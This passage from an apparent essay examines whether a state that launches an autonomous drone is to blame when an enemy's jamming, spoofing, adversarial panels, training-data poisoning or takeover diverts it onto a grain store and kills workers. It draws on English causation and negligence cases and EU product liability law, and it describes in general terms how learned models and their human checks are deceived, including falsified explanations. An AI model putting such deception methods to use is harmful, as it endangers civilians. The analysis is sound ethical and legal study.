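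The philosopher Michael Moore attacks the doctrine on different grounds. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, summarizes his basic position as the view that where the law uses causal ideas to decide who is liable, it ought to refer to a real relation that exists whatever anyone thinks about it. It is hard to see how a free choice could interrupt such a relation. The same physical steps connect A's launch to the deaths whether a radio engineer or a lightning strike disabled the drone's satellite receiver. If A escapes responsibility only when the engineer did it, the reason can't be that A's contribution disappeared. The doctrine must rest on something other than causation, presumably a view about fairness or respect for people's choices.

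Moore's account of causation has critics. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, concludes that metaphysics does not solve the law's standard puzzles, and that Moore's idea that causation comes in degrees has counterintuitive results. Wright objects that Moore relies too heavily on his own intuitions. But one can reject Moore's theory and still agree that free choices do not stop causes from operating.

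A defender of the doctrine can accept all this and treat the doctrine as a rule about fair punishment. According to the Court of Appeal, the legal scholar Andrew Simester values it because it keeps courts from punishing people for acts that are really someone else's. People who help a criminal can still be liable as accomplices, which seems reasonable for Stringer and Omar. But A is not B's accomplice, because A did not intentionally help its enemy. Under Simester's approach, then, a court could punish A's commander only for the commander's own wrongdoing.

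### Was the enemy's act free, deliberate and informed?

For Williams, a later person's act breaks the link only if that person is old enough to be responsible, is of sound mind, knows fully what they are doing, and is not under pressure created by the first person's conduct. Someone facing an incoming drone is under that kind of pressure, because the deployer sent it.

In *R v Pagett* (1983), Pagett held a teenage girl in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at police officers, who fired back and killed her. He argued that the officers' shots, not his, had caused her death. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction, holding that a reasonable act of self-defence provoked by the defendant's own act does not break the chain of causation. The officers fired deliberately, but they were not free in the relevant sense, because Pagett had left them so little choice.

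B's operators are in a similar position if they jam a drone heading for their depot. They did not invite the attack, and jamming is a modest response to it. If the officers' shots did not break the chain of causation from Pagett, it is hard to see why B's jamming should break the chain from A.

Pagett, however, was committing serious crimes when he fired at the police and used the girl as a shield, so the court could attach her death to an existing wrong. A's attack on an oil depot that supplies B's army may be lawful. *Pagett* therefore helps show that jamming leaves A connected to the deaths, but it doesn't show that A did anything wrong. The UK Supreme Court case *R v Durrell-Smith* (2026) concerns when one gunman can be criminally liable for a bystander whom another gunman hit. Two men had shot at each other in Birmingham after an argument in a nightclub. These facts may be a closer parallel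 in one respect, because neither gunman was a police officer.

The courts have also disagreed about how far a response to someone else's violence counts as free. In *R v Wallace* (2018), a woman had thrown acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain that doctors could not relieve. He asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and doctors gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' acts were free and voluntary, and so broke the chain of causation from the acid attack. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling, and Simester and other academic critics said its decision had departed from *Kennedy*.

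Self-defence can explain why B diverted the drone, but not always where B sent it. If B can use a false position to drop the drone in an empty field or to bring it to the grain store, the threat to the depot is no reason to choose the grain store. The same is true of an officer who has taken over the controls. *Pagett* would be poor support for A in those cases, because the police did not choose the girl as their target.

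B's act breaks the link only if B also knew enough. After *Field*, it can do so even if B didn't know the commander's hopes and plans. But B's jamming operators don't know where the drone will drift or that its model confuses silos with fuel tanks. They know only that an armed drone may come down somewhere else. Jamming it anyway could be reckless if the depot stands in a city, but it isn't a deliberate and informed attack on the store. Nor are the operators exploiting the situation A created, as Hart and Honoré's rule requires, since they would prefer that the drone had never come.

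Spoofing is much like jamming if B doesn't know the drone's target. Using the patterned panels is more deliberate, because B picks the building in advance and has time to think. But B may have believed the workers had left and meant to sacrifice only the grain. B would then have deliberately drawn the strike without deliberately killing anyone. Premise 2 is clearly true only if B knew, or at least fully expected, that people would be inside. A takeover satisfies this premise most easily, provided the officer at the controls can see the store and recognise what it is.

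### Did the enemy's act bring about the deaths?

Premise 3 has to mean that B's act accounts for the deaths so fully that they count as B's doing and not A's. It isn't enough that B's interference was a factual cause of the deaths, because A's launch was one too.

One way to check is to suppose that the drone's satellite receiver had failed by accident at the point where B jammed it. The drone would have drifted in the same way, its camera would have found the same silos, and its model would have made the same mistake. Although B made the drone drift, mistaking a grain store for an oil depot was a failure of the weapon A chose to send. If A would have had to answer for the deaths after an accidental failure, it should not escape responsibility merely because B caused the same fault by jamming.

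The result is different for the panels. The pattern that makes this model classify a silo as a fuel tank is unlikely to appear on a silo by accident, so the misclassification is attributable to B. A still contributed by choosing a model with this weakness. A pattern built for one model often fails against another, as the tests with printed umbrellas suggested, so A might have chosen a model on which these panels had no effect. But a weakness that causes harm only when someone designs an object to exploit it is a smaller contribution than an error the drone would have made in any bad weather.

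Spoofing the drone to a chosen point lies between these cases. B brings the drone to the grain store, and the model then makes a mistake without B's help, unless B knew of the error and was counting on it. If the drone attacks by coordinates alone, B's false position is enough to redirect the attack without any error by the model. In a takeover, the model plays no part, so it can't have made a mistake.

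The misclassification is not itself an intervening act. A model doesn't choose freely or understand what it is doing, so its error can't relieve B of responsibility the way a person's decision might.

Premise 3 is also weak because of what A had already set in motion. In *Kennedy* the supplier handed over a drug that would have hurt nobody if the other man had not taken it. Stringer gave Omar a reason to kill, but Omar could have decided not to. Williams contrasted persuading a person, who then decides what to do, with putting a kettle on the stove, where the heat makes the water boil. Launching an armed drone is more like heating the kettle. Unless someone stops the drone or it fails, it will explode, and B affects only where.

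If a man leaves a loaded rifle in an unlocked car and a thief takes it and shoots a stranger, the man gave the thief an opportunity, but the thief began the violence. It is different if a man fires at an opponent who knocks the barrel aside, and the bullet kills a passer-by. The shooter had already begun the violence, and his opponent only changed its direction. The shooter can't defend himself by saying that the opponent killed the passer-by, though he may be able to say that he was right to shoot and could not have expected what happened.

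Jamming resembles the case of the knocked barrel. A takeover is harder to classify, because the drone was already on its way to attack, but B's officer could have landed it in a field. Whether anyone died at the grain store depended on that officer's choice, just as the stranger's death depended on the thief's. If B had stolen the drone from A's airfield before launch, the case would be almost exactly like that of the rifle in the car, and A could be at fault only for guarding the drone badly.

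### When a deceived weapon becomes the enemy's tool

Suppose a poisoner gives a nurse a bottle labelled as medicine, and the nurse gives the contents to a patient, who dies. The nurse acted freely and deliberately but did not know what was in the bottle, so the nurse's act does not break the chain of causation. The law treats the poisoner as the killer and the nurse as an innocent agent, someone unwittingly used to commit another person's crime. Similarly, the Court of Appeal said that if the prosecution had proved that Field secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink and die, the murder charge would have been "perfectly straightforward". Farquhar would not have chosen to take the drug or known how dangerous it made the whisky.

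A drone can't strictly be an innocent agent, because it can't be guilty or innocent of anything. It also makes no human decision that might break the causal chain and would have to be accounted for. But the idea behind the doctrine still helps to decide when a deceived weapon has become the enemy's instrument. A reasonable test is whether B meant to bring about the strike, chose what it would hit, and could rely on the drone's ordinary working to carry it out. By this test, a drone is B's instrument if it dives on a grain store because B gave it a false position for that purpose, even though no one in B touched its controls, but not if it wanders there after jamming.

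Even so, the drone is still A's instrument. When it dives on the silos, it is carrying out A's order to destroy fuel tanks. More than one person can use a tool at the same time, and the law does not always excuse a human intermediary. Blomberg describes a variant in which Stringer lies to Omar, using forged evidence that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner. Under the German doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator", courts could convict both Stringer and Omar as perpetrators of Mouzone's murder.

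Omar's position is worse than the commander's, though, because Omar knew he was killing a man. Stringer deceived him only about a reason for doing so. A's commander did not know that the strike would kill workers at a grain store, and in that respect is closer to the nurse.

The comparison fits best when B has poisoned the training data. In that case, B has deceived A's engineers and commander as well as the drone, and has used A's own forces to kill. B remains responsible even though the commander's launch is the last human act before the deaths, because the commander knew no more about the false labels than a drinker knows about a sedative that someone has slipped into the glass.

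Whether A's side shares the blame depends on whether it should have known about the deception. If the nurse noticed that the seal on the bottle was broken and gave the medicine anyway, the nurse would share the blame, though the poisoner would still be a murderer. B's guilt likewise doesn't show that the testing team did its job, and the team would share the blame if it skipped a check that would have revealed the false labels.

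### A machine's learning as a superseding cause

A separate argument for clearing the deployer doesn't require an enemy. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, suggests that courts could view a learning AI system's experiences as a superseding cause of the harm it does. A superseding cause is an intervening force or act that is enough to prevent liability for someone whose conduct was a factual cause of the harm. The reasoning is close to Matthias's. Even careful designers can't control or predict what the system will learn from once it leaves them. Scherer thinks a commander may have similar difficulty predicting how an autonomous weapon will react to unforeseen events in combat.

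An enemy's act is supposed to clear the deployer because another person freely chose it, whereas a weapon's learning is supposed to do so because nobody could have foreseen the result. The argument from learning applies only to weapons that learn after fielding, so it doesn't cover a drone whose model stays fixed, however badly the model performs. It also depends on what has to be foreseeable. Engineers may be unable to say which mistake an adaptive weapon will learn to make, but they can foresee that it may learn to make some. A commander who sends it to attack near civilians has accepted that risk, much as a person who releases an untrained guard dog in a park can foresee a bite without knowing whom. Scherer raises the argument to show that nobody may be liable, which he regards as a problem, and does not claim that deployers deserve to be excused.

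The two defences are also hard to combine. Suppose B spends months setting out decoys so that A's adaptive drones will learn to treat silos as fuel tanks, and the plan works. A has to argue that B could predict what the drones would learn to show that the deaths were B's doing, but that the result was unforeseeable to show that the learning was a superseding cause. A could reply that only B knew about the decoys, which may well be true. But then A's defence is that B deceived it, and the weapon's ability to learn adds nothing to that defence.

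## When the interference was to be expected

Deception is a weaker excuse for someone whose job is to guard against it. A night watchman who believes a burglar's story and lets him in has failed at his job, while a houseguest who makes the same mistake deserves some sympathy. Courts similarly hold that a person with a duty to guard against a particular wrong is not excused because someone else committed it. So if A's commander neglected a duty to guard against enemy interference, the fact that B interfered does not by itself excuse the commander.

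### The unlocked door

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left alone in a house went out to fetch wallpaper and did not lock the front door. A thief stole valuables, and the householder sued the decorator. The decorator relied on Lord Sumner's earlier statement that people at fault do not generally answer for an injury that a stranger deliberately inflicts, but the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. Lord Justice Tucker's reasoning, which appears in the Court of Appeal's *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), was that the decorator's negligence lay in failing to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened". Locking the door was a precaution against theft, so the thief's deliberate act could not excuse the decorator's failure to lock it.

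The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, and a criminal court would treat the theft as the thief's doing alone. But the householder's claim was about whether the decorator had done what he was there to do.

*Rushbond* itself began with an unlocked door. An architect visited an empty cinema in Leeds, let himself in at the side, switched off the alarm and spent about an hour looking round without relocking the door. The owner says that an intruder slipped in and later started a fire, and claims about £6.5 million from the architect's firm. Lord Justice Coulson thought it at least arguable that the firm owed the owner a duty, because the architect had turned a secure building into an insecure one. (The court had to decide only whether the claim was arguable, so it made no finding of negligence.)

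*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) extended the idea to people whom the defendant was supposed to control. Three officers had taken ten boys from a borstal, a kind of prison for young offenders, to work on an island in Poole Harbour. One night, while the officers were in bed, seven of the boys escaped, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe a duty of care to the second yacht's owner. The officers should have expected something like this, because the boys needed a boat to leave the island. But Lord Reid thought that an earlier wrongdoer should have to answer for a later human act only if that act was very likely, and not just a foreseeable possibility.

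Both decisions depend on the idea of harm within the risk, which is the kind of harm whose likelihood made the earlier conduct wrong. Suppose the householder had come home early, leaned on the door believing it was locked, and fallen into the hall. The decorator's carelessness would also have caused the fall, but the fall would not have been harm within the risk, because people lock doors to keep intruders out.

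Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, similarly describes the later event as a prospect one might sensibly mention when explaining why the defendant should not have acted. In a New Zealand case, a man knocked a woman unconscious and left her on a beach below the high-water mark, where she drowned. The court held that he had caused her death. The tide is a good reason not to leave an unconscious person there. In an American case, a man shot someone who then caught scarlet fever from the surgeon and died, and the court quashed the conviction. The risk of catching a disease from the surgeon is not a reason one would sensibly give for not shooting someone.

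### A tap without a lock

The House of Lords decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998) is closer to the oil depot case, because it concerned a stranger's interference with dangerous equipment. A company kept diesel in a tank near a river. A barrier around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had attached a pipe that carried the oil to a drum outside the barrier, apparently to make it easier to draw. In March 1995 someone opened the tap, which had no lock, and the whole tank drained into the river.

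The court never established who did it. The company had opponents in the area, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to start the next day. The Crown Court found that interference was "an ever-present possibility" and that the company had caused the pollution even if a stranger's act was the major cause, so it upheld the conviction.

The House of Lords agreed. According to the Estates Gazette's report of the case, magistrates should decide whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. An act that was a normal fact of life does not clear the defendant, even if nobody could have foreseen it.

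This is harsher than Lord Reid's standard, partly because a company could be guilty of causing pollution without knowing about it. Lord Hoffmann stressed in *Empress Car* that answers about causation "will differ according to the purpose for which the question is asked". In *Kennedy*, the heroin case, the House of Lords later explained that *Empress Car* had not laid down general rules of causation for the criminal law. *Empress Car* is therefore weak support for convicting A's commander of killing anyone, though it is better evidence that people who keep dangerous things have to allow for strangers tampering with them.

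Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US civil law, provides that a third person's act, whether innocent, negligent or criminal, does not prevent someone from being liable for the resulting harm if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make them negligent. The *Restatement (Third)* applies the idea of harm within the risk directly. When another person's independent act helps to cause a harm, the earlier wrongdoer is liable only if it results from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful.

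### The argument against the deployer

Applied to the drone, the argument runs as follows:

1. If conduct is wrong because of the danger that someone will interfere and cause a certain kind of harm, then interference that causes harm of that kind does not excuse it.
2. Enemies try to defeat weapons, and deployers know it.
3. One danger of such interference is that a weapon will strike civilians instead of its target, and this danger made it wrong for A's commander to launch the drone with so little protection.
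4. B interfered, and the drone killed civilians instead of striking the depot.
5. So B's interference does not excuse A's commander.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Armies routinely jam and spoof drones, and Sparrow already expected attacks on drones' radio links in 2007. Premise 4 just describes the case.

Premise 3 is the disputed one, because it includes the claim that A was at fault, which nothing else in the argument proves. Someone who accepts the other premises still has to decide whether the commander should have launched this drone, with this model, so near a grain store. If not, A can't reply that its carelessness stopped mattering once B interfered, but the argument doesn't apply if the launch was careful enough.

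Premise 1 also requires harm of the right kind. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a company left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key in the ignition. Some nine hours later, an unidentified person driving it hit and killed a woman. The Court of Appeal held that the company was not responsible for her death. In *Rushbond*, Coulson considered *Topp* a difficult case that establishes no particular principle. He thought the critical point was that nobody could have foreseen that a thief would drive so badly so long after taking the bus.

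Suppose B jams A's drone and it comes down intact in a field, where a thief removes the explosive and uses it a year later to rob a bank. A's launch would be a factual cause of the robbery, but the risk of a bank robbery is not among the main reasons for taking care with a drone. At the grain store, by contrast, an armed drone hit the wrong building and killed the people inside, which is the first risk anyone would worry about.

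The argument also applies to poisoned training data, although B then commits the wrong before the launch. A testing team that skipped a reasonable check for tampering is in much the same position as the decorator.

### Foreseeing the type but not the method

A's commander may say that nobody on A's side had seen anything like B's panels. Suppose A's engineers tested the model against every published adversarial pattern, and B then designed a new one. In that case, A foresaw the type of interference (an object made to fool the model) but not the method (this particular pattern on these silos).

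In *National Rivers Authority v Wright Engineering* (1993), an English court accepted a similar plea from a company after vandals caused pollution to escape from its premises. The company had suffered vandalism before, but the court held that this incident was too different from the earlier ones to be foreseeable. The House of Lords overruled that decision in *Empress Car*. Where vandalism is a normal fact of life, a company can't escape responsibility just because a vandal did something unusual.

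The plea that an attack was unforeseeable is particularly weak for adversarial inputs. An attacker with knowledge of the model can use a computer to search for patterns that fool it, so a good attack will often be new in its details. If armies were responsible only for patterns they had already seen, they would rarely have to answer for the harm when a competent enemy deceived their weapons.

But a description of the type of interference can also be so broad that it covers everything. "The enemy will do something to the drone" is foreseeable in every war, and it doesn't help a commander decide what to do. A description is probably specific enough if it points to a precaution that would have worked against the method the enemy used.

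If A foresees that some objects will fool the model, it can restrict the drone's attacks to a small area around the depot, or add a sensor that does not rely on appearance. Neither precaution requires A to know B's pattern. The pattern's novelty is a good excuse if A took every reasonable general precaution and only knowledge of that particular pattern could have helped, but not if A unreasonably left out a precaution that would have saved the workers.

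The precaution also has to suit the type of interference. A geographical limit helps against panels, since the drone's position reading is still correct. It does little against spoofing, because a false reading may place the drone inside the permitted area when it is outside.

An army may have an excuse when the type of interference is wholly new. Before anyone had discovered adversarial inputs, an army that fielded a learned model could honestly have said it had no reason to look for the weakness. That excuse has been unavailable since at least 2022, when Amoroso and colleagues described the danger to weapons.

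Deciding whether interference was to be expected takes judgement about how likely it had to be and who had to know about it. Simester observes that an extreme tide that comes once in 20 years is doubtless extraordinary and a weekly one is not, but that where to draw the line between them "demands argument rather than stipulation". He also imagines a city-dweller who knows nothing about tides and attacks someone by the water in a fishing village, where everyone knows that the year's highest tide is due that evening. It is unclear whether the villagers' knowledge should count against the attacker.

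An officer may never have heard of adversarial inputs, even though State A's own engineers know about them. It would be harsh to blame the officer for that ignorance if the army provided no training. State A can't use the same excuse, because it employs both the officer and the engineers and could have made sure that they talked to each other.

### Defective products in European law

European law applies a version of the rule to manufacturers without requiring proof of fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for death, injury and some kinds of property damage that defective products cause. Article 13 does not let a manufacturer reduce or avoid this compensation just because a third party's act or omission also helped to cause the damage. The 1985 directive that this one replaces had a corresponding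 article.

This covers people who exploit cybersecurity weaknesses, provided that the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If a badly secured control link makes a delivery drone defective, and a hacker uses the link to crash the drone into a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation, though national law may let the manufacturer recover money from the hacker.

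The new rules apply to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A drone that a company sold earlier stays under the 1985 rules. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) reproduces, was "after 9 December 2026", so neither directive covered products marketed on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

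The European Union's product liability directive does not exclude weapons. It covers all movable goods and software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it excludes nuclear accidents covered by treaties. A company that sells an armed drone to an army within the EU could therefore fall under it.

The deployer is much harder to hold liable. Article 8 makes manufacturers, importers and certain other suppliers liable, but not users. An army that builds a drone for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but it has a defence if it neither marketed the drone nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which a military strike surely is not.

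Even a claim against the company that sold the drone would be difficult, because a court would have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a machine built to explode. The workers' families could claim for the deaths, but the owner of the grain store could not claim for the silos, because they were used only for business.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. With B's panels, the manufacturer has a better case if the defect is the model's reaction to one pattern that B kept secret than if it is the model's general weakness to adversarial patterns, which researchers have known about for years. EU countries may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, although new rules must be limited to particular categories of product and serve a public interest.

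### Does the rule prove too much?

Any weapon or soldier can be deceived. Gunners shell decoys, pilots bomb the wrong bridge, and infantry walk into ambushes because of false radio messages. If armies are to blame for any harm they can foresee, they are to blame for all harm that enemy deception helps cause, and autonomous weapons are no worse than rifles in this respect.

A numerical example makes the objection clearer. Suppose each time A launches a drone, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B will divert it onto civilians. Over 2,000 independent launches, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A can be fairly confident that such a strike will happen at some point in a long war, even if each launch is as careful as anyone could reasonably ask.

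English judges have had the same worry about burglars and vandals. In *P. Perl v Camden* (1984), a council failed to keep an effective lock on a building despite earlier burglaries there, and thieves broke through the wall into the storeroom next door. The Court of Appeal rejected the neighbour's claim. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people set fire to an empty cinema, and the House of Lords held that its owners did not have to pay for the damage next door. Lord Goff said that foreseeability alone could not solve such problems.

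Coulson explained in *Rushbond* that the owners in *Perl* and *Littlewoods* had done nothing, whereas the architect had made matters worse. A's commander launched an armed drone, so those two cases are of little help to A.

*Lamb v Camden* (1981) suits A better. A council's building work burst a water main and made a house uninhabitable. Squatters moved in and did about £30,000 of damage. The Court of Appeal did not make the council pay for what the squatters did. Lord Denning acknowledged that duty, remoteness and causation are devices for limiting liability, and that where to set the limit is a question of policy.

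The objection succeeds against anyone who argues that A is to blame because A foresaw the strike. It does not defeat the full argument, since premise 3 requires the launch to have been wrong as well as risky. But critics of autonomous weapons who give this reply have to show that fielding the drone was careless by a standard that ordinary guns and soldiers can meet, and the fact that an enemy can fool the drone is not enough to show that.

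### Liability and blame

In *Stansbie*, the decorator had to pay for the stolen valuables, but that did not make him a thief. Simester gives an example in which civil and criminal law differ. One man beats another and leaves him unconscious in a dangerous part of a city, foreseeing that a rival gang may find him. A member of the gang finds him and shoots him dead. The first man would typically be liable for the death in civil law, but under the criminal law he has not killed anyone. Since lawyers can reach both results on the same facts, neither result settles who is morally to blame. The European directive is an even poorer guide to blame, because a manufacturer can be liable under it without having been careless.

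This is a good reason not to apply the civil cases directly to ethics. But people also use the idea of harm within the risk when no money is at stake. If a bodyguard slips away for a drink and someone murders the client, the client's family will blame the bodyguard for being careless with the client's life, and the murderer's guilt would not excuse the bodyguard. That carelessness is a lesser wrong than murder, but still a serious one. By the same reasoning, A's commander could be to blame for being careless with the workers' lives, but not for attacking them.

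A harder objection is that foreseeing another person's wrong does not make someone responsible for it. Suppose a woman testifies against a gang, knowing that it will probably kill her neighbour in revenge. The neighbour would have lived if the woman had kept quiet, but it would be cruel to hold her responsible for the killing.

*Mitchell v Glasgow City Council* (2009) had some of the same features. The council called in a tenant who had regularly threatened to kill his neighbour, and warned him that he could be evicted. It did not tell the neighbour about the meeting. About an hour later the tenant fatally attacked him. The House of Lords held that the council had not made itself responsible for protecting the neighbour from the tenant's crimes.

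If foreseeing a crime were enough to make someone complicit in it, anyone prepared to commit one could make other people's innocent acts wrong just by threatening to respond with violence. In war, this would reward ruthlessness. B could make it wrong for A to attack its depots by warning that it would steer every drone A sent into a crowd.

The objection is persuasive about the witness, whose testimony endangers nobody unless the gang decides to kill. It is less persuasive about A, whose drone carries explosives and can hit the wrong building even if B does nothing wrong. The bodyguard example also shows that people can be to blame for failing to guard against a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's guilt.

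But the objection limits what A answers for. If B deliberately directs the drone at people, A is to blame at most for making that too easy. And if A took reasonable care, B's willingness to commit a crime should not by itself make a justified attack wrongful.

### What is different in war

The thief, the vandal and the boys on the island had no right to do what they did. In war, however, armies expect deception and the laws of war permit much of it, and B has no duty to leave A's drone working.

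*Empress Car*'s test becomes easier to apply in war. InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, summarises the test as a matter of fact and degree, which magistrates decide by using their common sense about what happens in the locality. False satellite signals and jamming are a normal fact of life near a front line, though false signals would be extraordinary over an English market town.

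A may also have no wrongdoer to blame, for example if B lawfully jams a drone on its way to destroy a depot and takes proper care in doing so. For A, the jamming is then rather like the tide in the New Zealand case, a hazard that A had to take into account before acting. The American rule in section 449 covers innocent acts as well as criminal ones, so the argument against A does not depend on showing that B did wrong.

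But a commander who should expect deception need not expect every use of it. A should expect B to jam drones near an oil depot and to accept some risk that one will come down in the wrong place. A has much less reason to expect that B will fix panels to a grain store full of its own civilian workers, or that one of B's officers will take over a drone and fly it into them. Those acts might well count as extraordinary.

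So the interference that A should most expect tends to leave B with little control over where the drone strikes. A takeover gives A the best excuse on this test, as it did on the question of whether B acted freely and knowingly. The excuse would be much weaker if B had already flown captured drones into its own towns. It would also be weaker if the people nearby belonged to a group that B's government was persecuting, or if B had emptied most of its grain stores and might easily have thought this one was empty too.

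The decorator had an easier task than A. He could have locked the door in a second, and the police helped deter thieves, whereas no police force protects A's drones. B studies the drones in secret and will keep looking for weaknesses after A has fixed the ones A knows about. This gives A more reason than any householder to build in protection, but it also means A can't prevent every diversion, so a successful one doesn't by itself prove that A was careless.

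## Whether it is wrong to field a weapon that can be manipulated

A careless deployer may be reckless or negligent. A reckless person is aware of a risk that makes an act unreasonable and goes ahead anyway. A negligent person isn't aware of the risk but ought to have been, and ought to have taken precautions. Greenberg (2023), in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, describes this as the standard distinction in English and American criminal law. It also applies to moral fault.

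Recklessness and negligence both require an unreasonable risk. Suppose A's commander knows that B may divert the drone, but destroying the depot is important enough to justify the risk and A has taken every reasonable precaution. Launching the drone is then neither, even if B diverts it and the workers at the grain store die.

### What the deployer knew or should have known

To be reckless, a commander must be aware that B might divert the drone onto civilians, but needn't be thinking about it at launch. In Greenberg's example, a driver shifts to a lower gear before a roundabout because she knows she needs to, without saying so to herself. An officer who learned about spoofing at last month's briefing can be aware of the risk in the same way, even while thinking about the weather.

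It is less clear how much detail the officer must be aware of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), some philosophers hold that people are to blame for a result only if they believed a result of exactly that kind could follow. Others think a more general belief is enough. The more general view is more plausible for weapons. An officer who knew that B might make the drone hit an occupied building shouldn't escape blame just because they never thought of grain stores.

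Negligence depends on what the deployer had reason to find out. Before launch, the commander should ask at least what interference B has used nearby, how the drone behaves under it, and who lives or works where the drone might come down. The commander can't test the model personally, so the army must test it, perhaps as part of its legal review of the weapon, and pass on the results. A commander who skips the briefing can't plead ignorance of what it covered. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an omission a "benighting act", because it leaves a person unaware that their later conduct is wrong.

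Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, argue that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they knowingly did something wrong earlier. Suppose a member of A's testing team forgets to check the labels on the training pictures. On Zimmerman's view, the tester is blameless unless the lapse resulted from something the tester knew was wrong, such as turning up drunk. If nobody else on A's side knowingly did anything wrong either, nobody there is to blame for missing B's false labels.

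Critics reply that people can be blamed if they should and could have known better. In an example from the philosopher George Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, then gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets it. She never decided to neglect the dog, but most people would probably blame her. Whether or not she is to blame, an army has less excuse, because it knows that people forget things and can require someone else to check. Mukherji (2025), in *The moral status of institutional negligence*, similarly argues that institutions can be blamed for negligent harm because they can shape their own character to avoid much of it.

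Recklessness is usually worse than negligence. Greenberg argues that this is because someone who is aware of a risk is better able to respond to it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff instead defines reckless people as those who accept a risk as worth taking, and he thinks some of them show this by caring so little about the victim that they fail to notice the risk. Greenberg replies that nobody can accept a risk without being aware of it. If a commander never wonders whether anyone works near the depot, Duff could call this recklessness, while Greenberg would call it negligence, but it could be a serious fault on either view.

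### Better behaviour and worse security

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a robot from firing when the laws of war forbid it. Since robots don't suffer from stress or battle fatigue, he expected them to commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, Klincewicz (2015) objects that such software would make weapons easier to hack.

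The objection starts from an old puzzle in AI called the frame problem, which is how a machine can tell which facts matter without working through all of them. In an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, and fails to consider that the bomb is on the wagon too. Engineers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It is still establishing that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A weapon on a battlefield faces the same problem with far more facts to sort through. Klincewicz's argument then runs:

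1. A weapon can obey the laws of war only if it can tell which facts matter in a confusing scene.
2. Software that can do this will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software has more bugs, and attackers exploit bugs.
4. So weapons that can obey the laws of war will be especially easy to hack.
5. The harm from hacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of weapons that never disobey orders under stress.
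6. So armies should not deploy them.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense told its designers to minimise unintended attacks by autonomous weapons and to protect the weapons against tampering. If Klincewicz is right, minimising unintended attacks makes the weapons hard, perhaps impossible, to secure.

Step 3 is generally true, but how easily an enemy can hack a weapon also depends on which parts of it the enemy can reach. Klincewicz admits that sealing the weapon off from all communication would make it very hard to hijack. But he thinks it would then suit only predictable places such as open desert or sea, and that with no human in control it would be hard to say who was responsible for its mistakes. The worry about responsibility is weaker than it looks, because somebody still chose to launch the weapon.

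The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Klincewicz concedes in a note that he takes for granted. Supporting that step would require estimating how often enemies would hack the weapons and how many people would die, then comparing this with how often soldiers kill unlawfully. The argument therefore gives armies a reason to make that comparison before fielding a weapon, but doesn't show what the result would be.

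Klincewicz also left machine learning aside, but the drone in the oil depot case depends on it. B's panels make the drone's model classify a silo as a fuel tank while the model is running exactly as its engineers built it, so B doesn't need to exploit a programmer's mistake.

Amoroso and colleagues have a stronger case against learned models in particular, because an army can usually fix an ordinary bug once it finds it, but a software update is unlikely to remove a weakness that they consider inherent in deep learning. That is still so even though some defences have since done well in tests.

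Amoroso and colleagues also raise a problem with predictability. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon might meet that standard on a test range but fail it as soon as an enemy attacks its model. Amoroso and colleagues call for precaution, with a high standard of human control so that a person can act as a "fail-safe" when the machine goes wrong, but they don't conclude that armies must give up every such weapon.

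### When the human sees the same false data

Suppose the drone sends its proposed target to one of A's officers, who must approve the strike. The chance of a wrong strike is then the chance that the drone errs multiplied by the chance that the officer misses the error. If the drone errs on 2% of sorties and the officer misses one error in ten, wrong strikes fall to 0.2% of sorties. But if whatever deceived the drone also deceives the officer, the officer might miss nine errors in ten, and wrong strikes fall only to 1.8%.

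How often the officer misses errors depends on what B has falsified and what the officer can see. An officer looking at the camera image would see a silo with strange panels on it and might well refuse, but one looking at a map with a symbol marked "fuel tank" would see only the model's mistake. The same is true if B has poisoned the training data.

The check is much weaker against spoofing. The officer's map shows the drone over the depot, and the camera shows round steel structures, which the officer expects to find there. To notice the error, the officer would need enough time to compare the roads and buildings in the picture with earlier photographs of the depot. If B jams the link, the officer gets no picture, so A has to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link should give up or attack on its own.

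Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy can also attack systems that only advise a human. An explanation of the machine's choice may not help, because the enemy can falsify it too. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still recognised the truck, but its explanation module attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky behind it. An officer who received that explanation might wrongly reject a correct answer. It would be more dangerous if an enemy could produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

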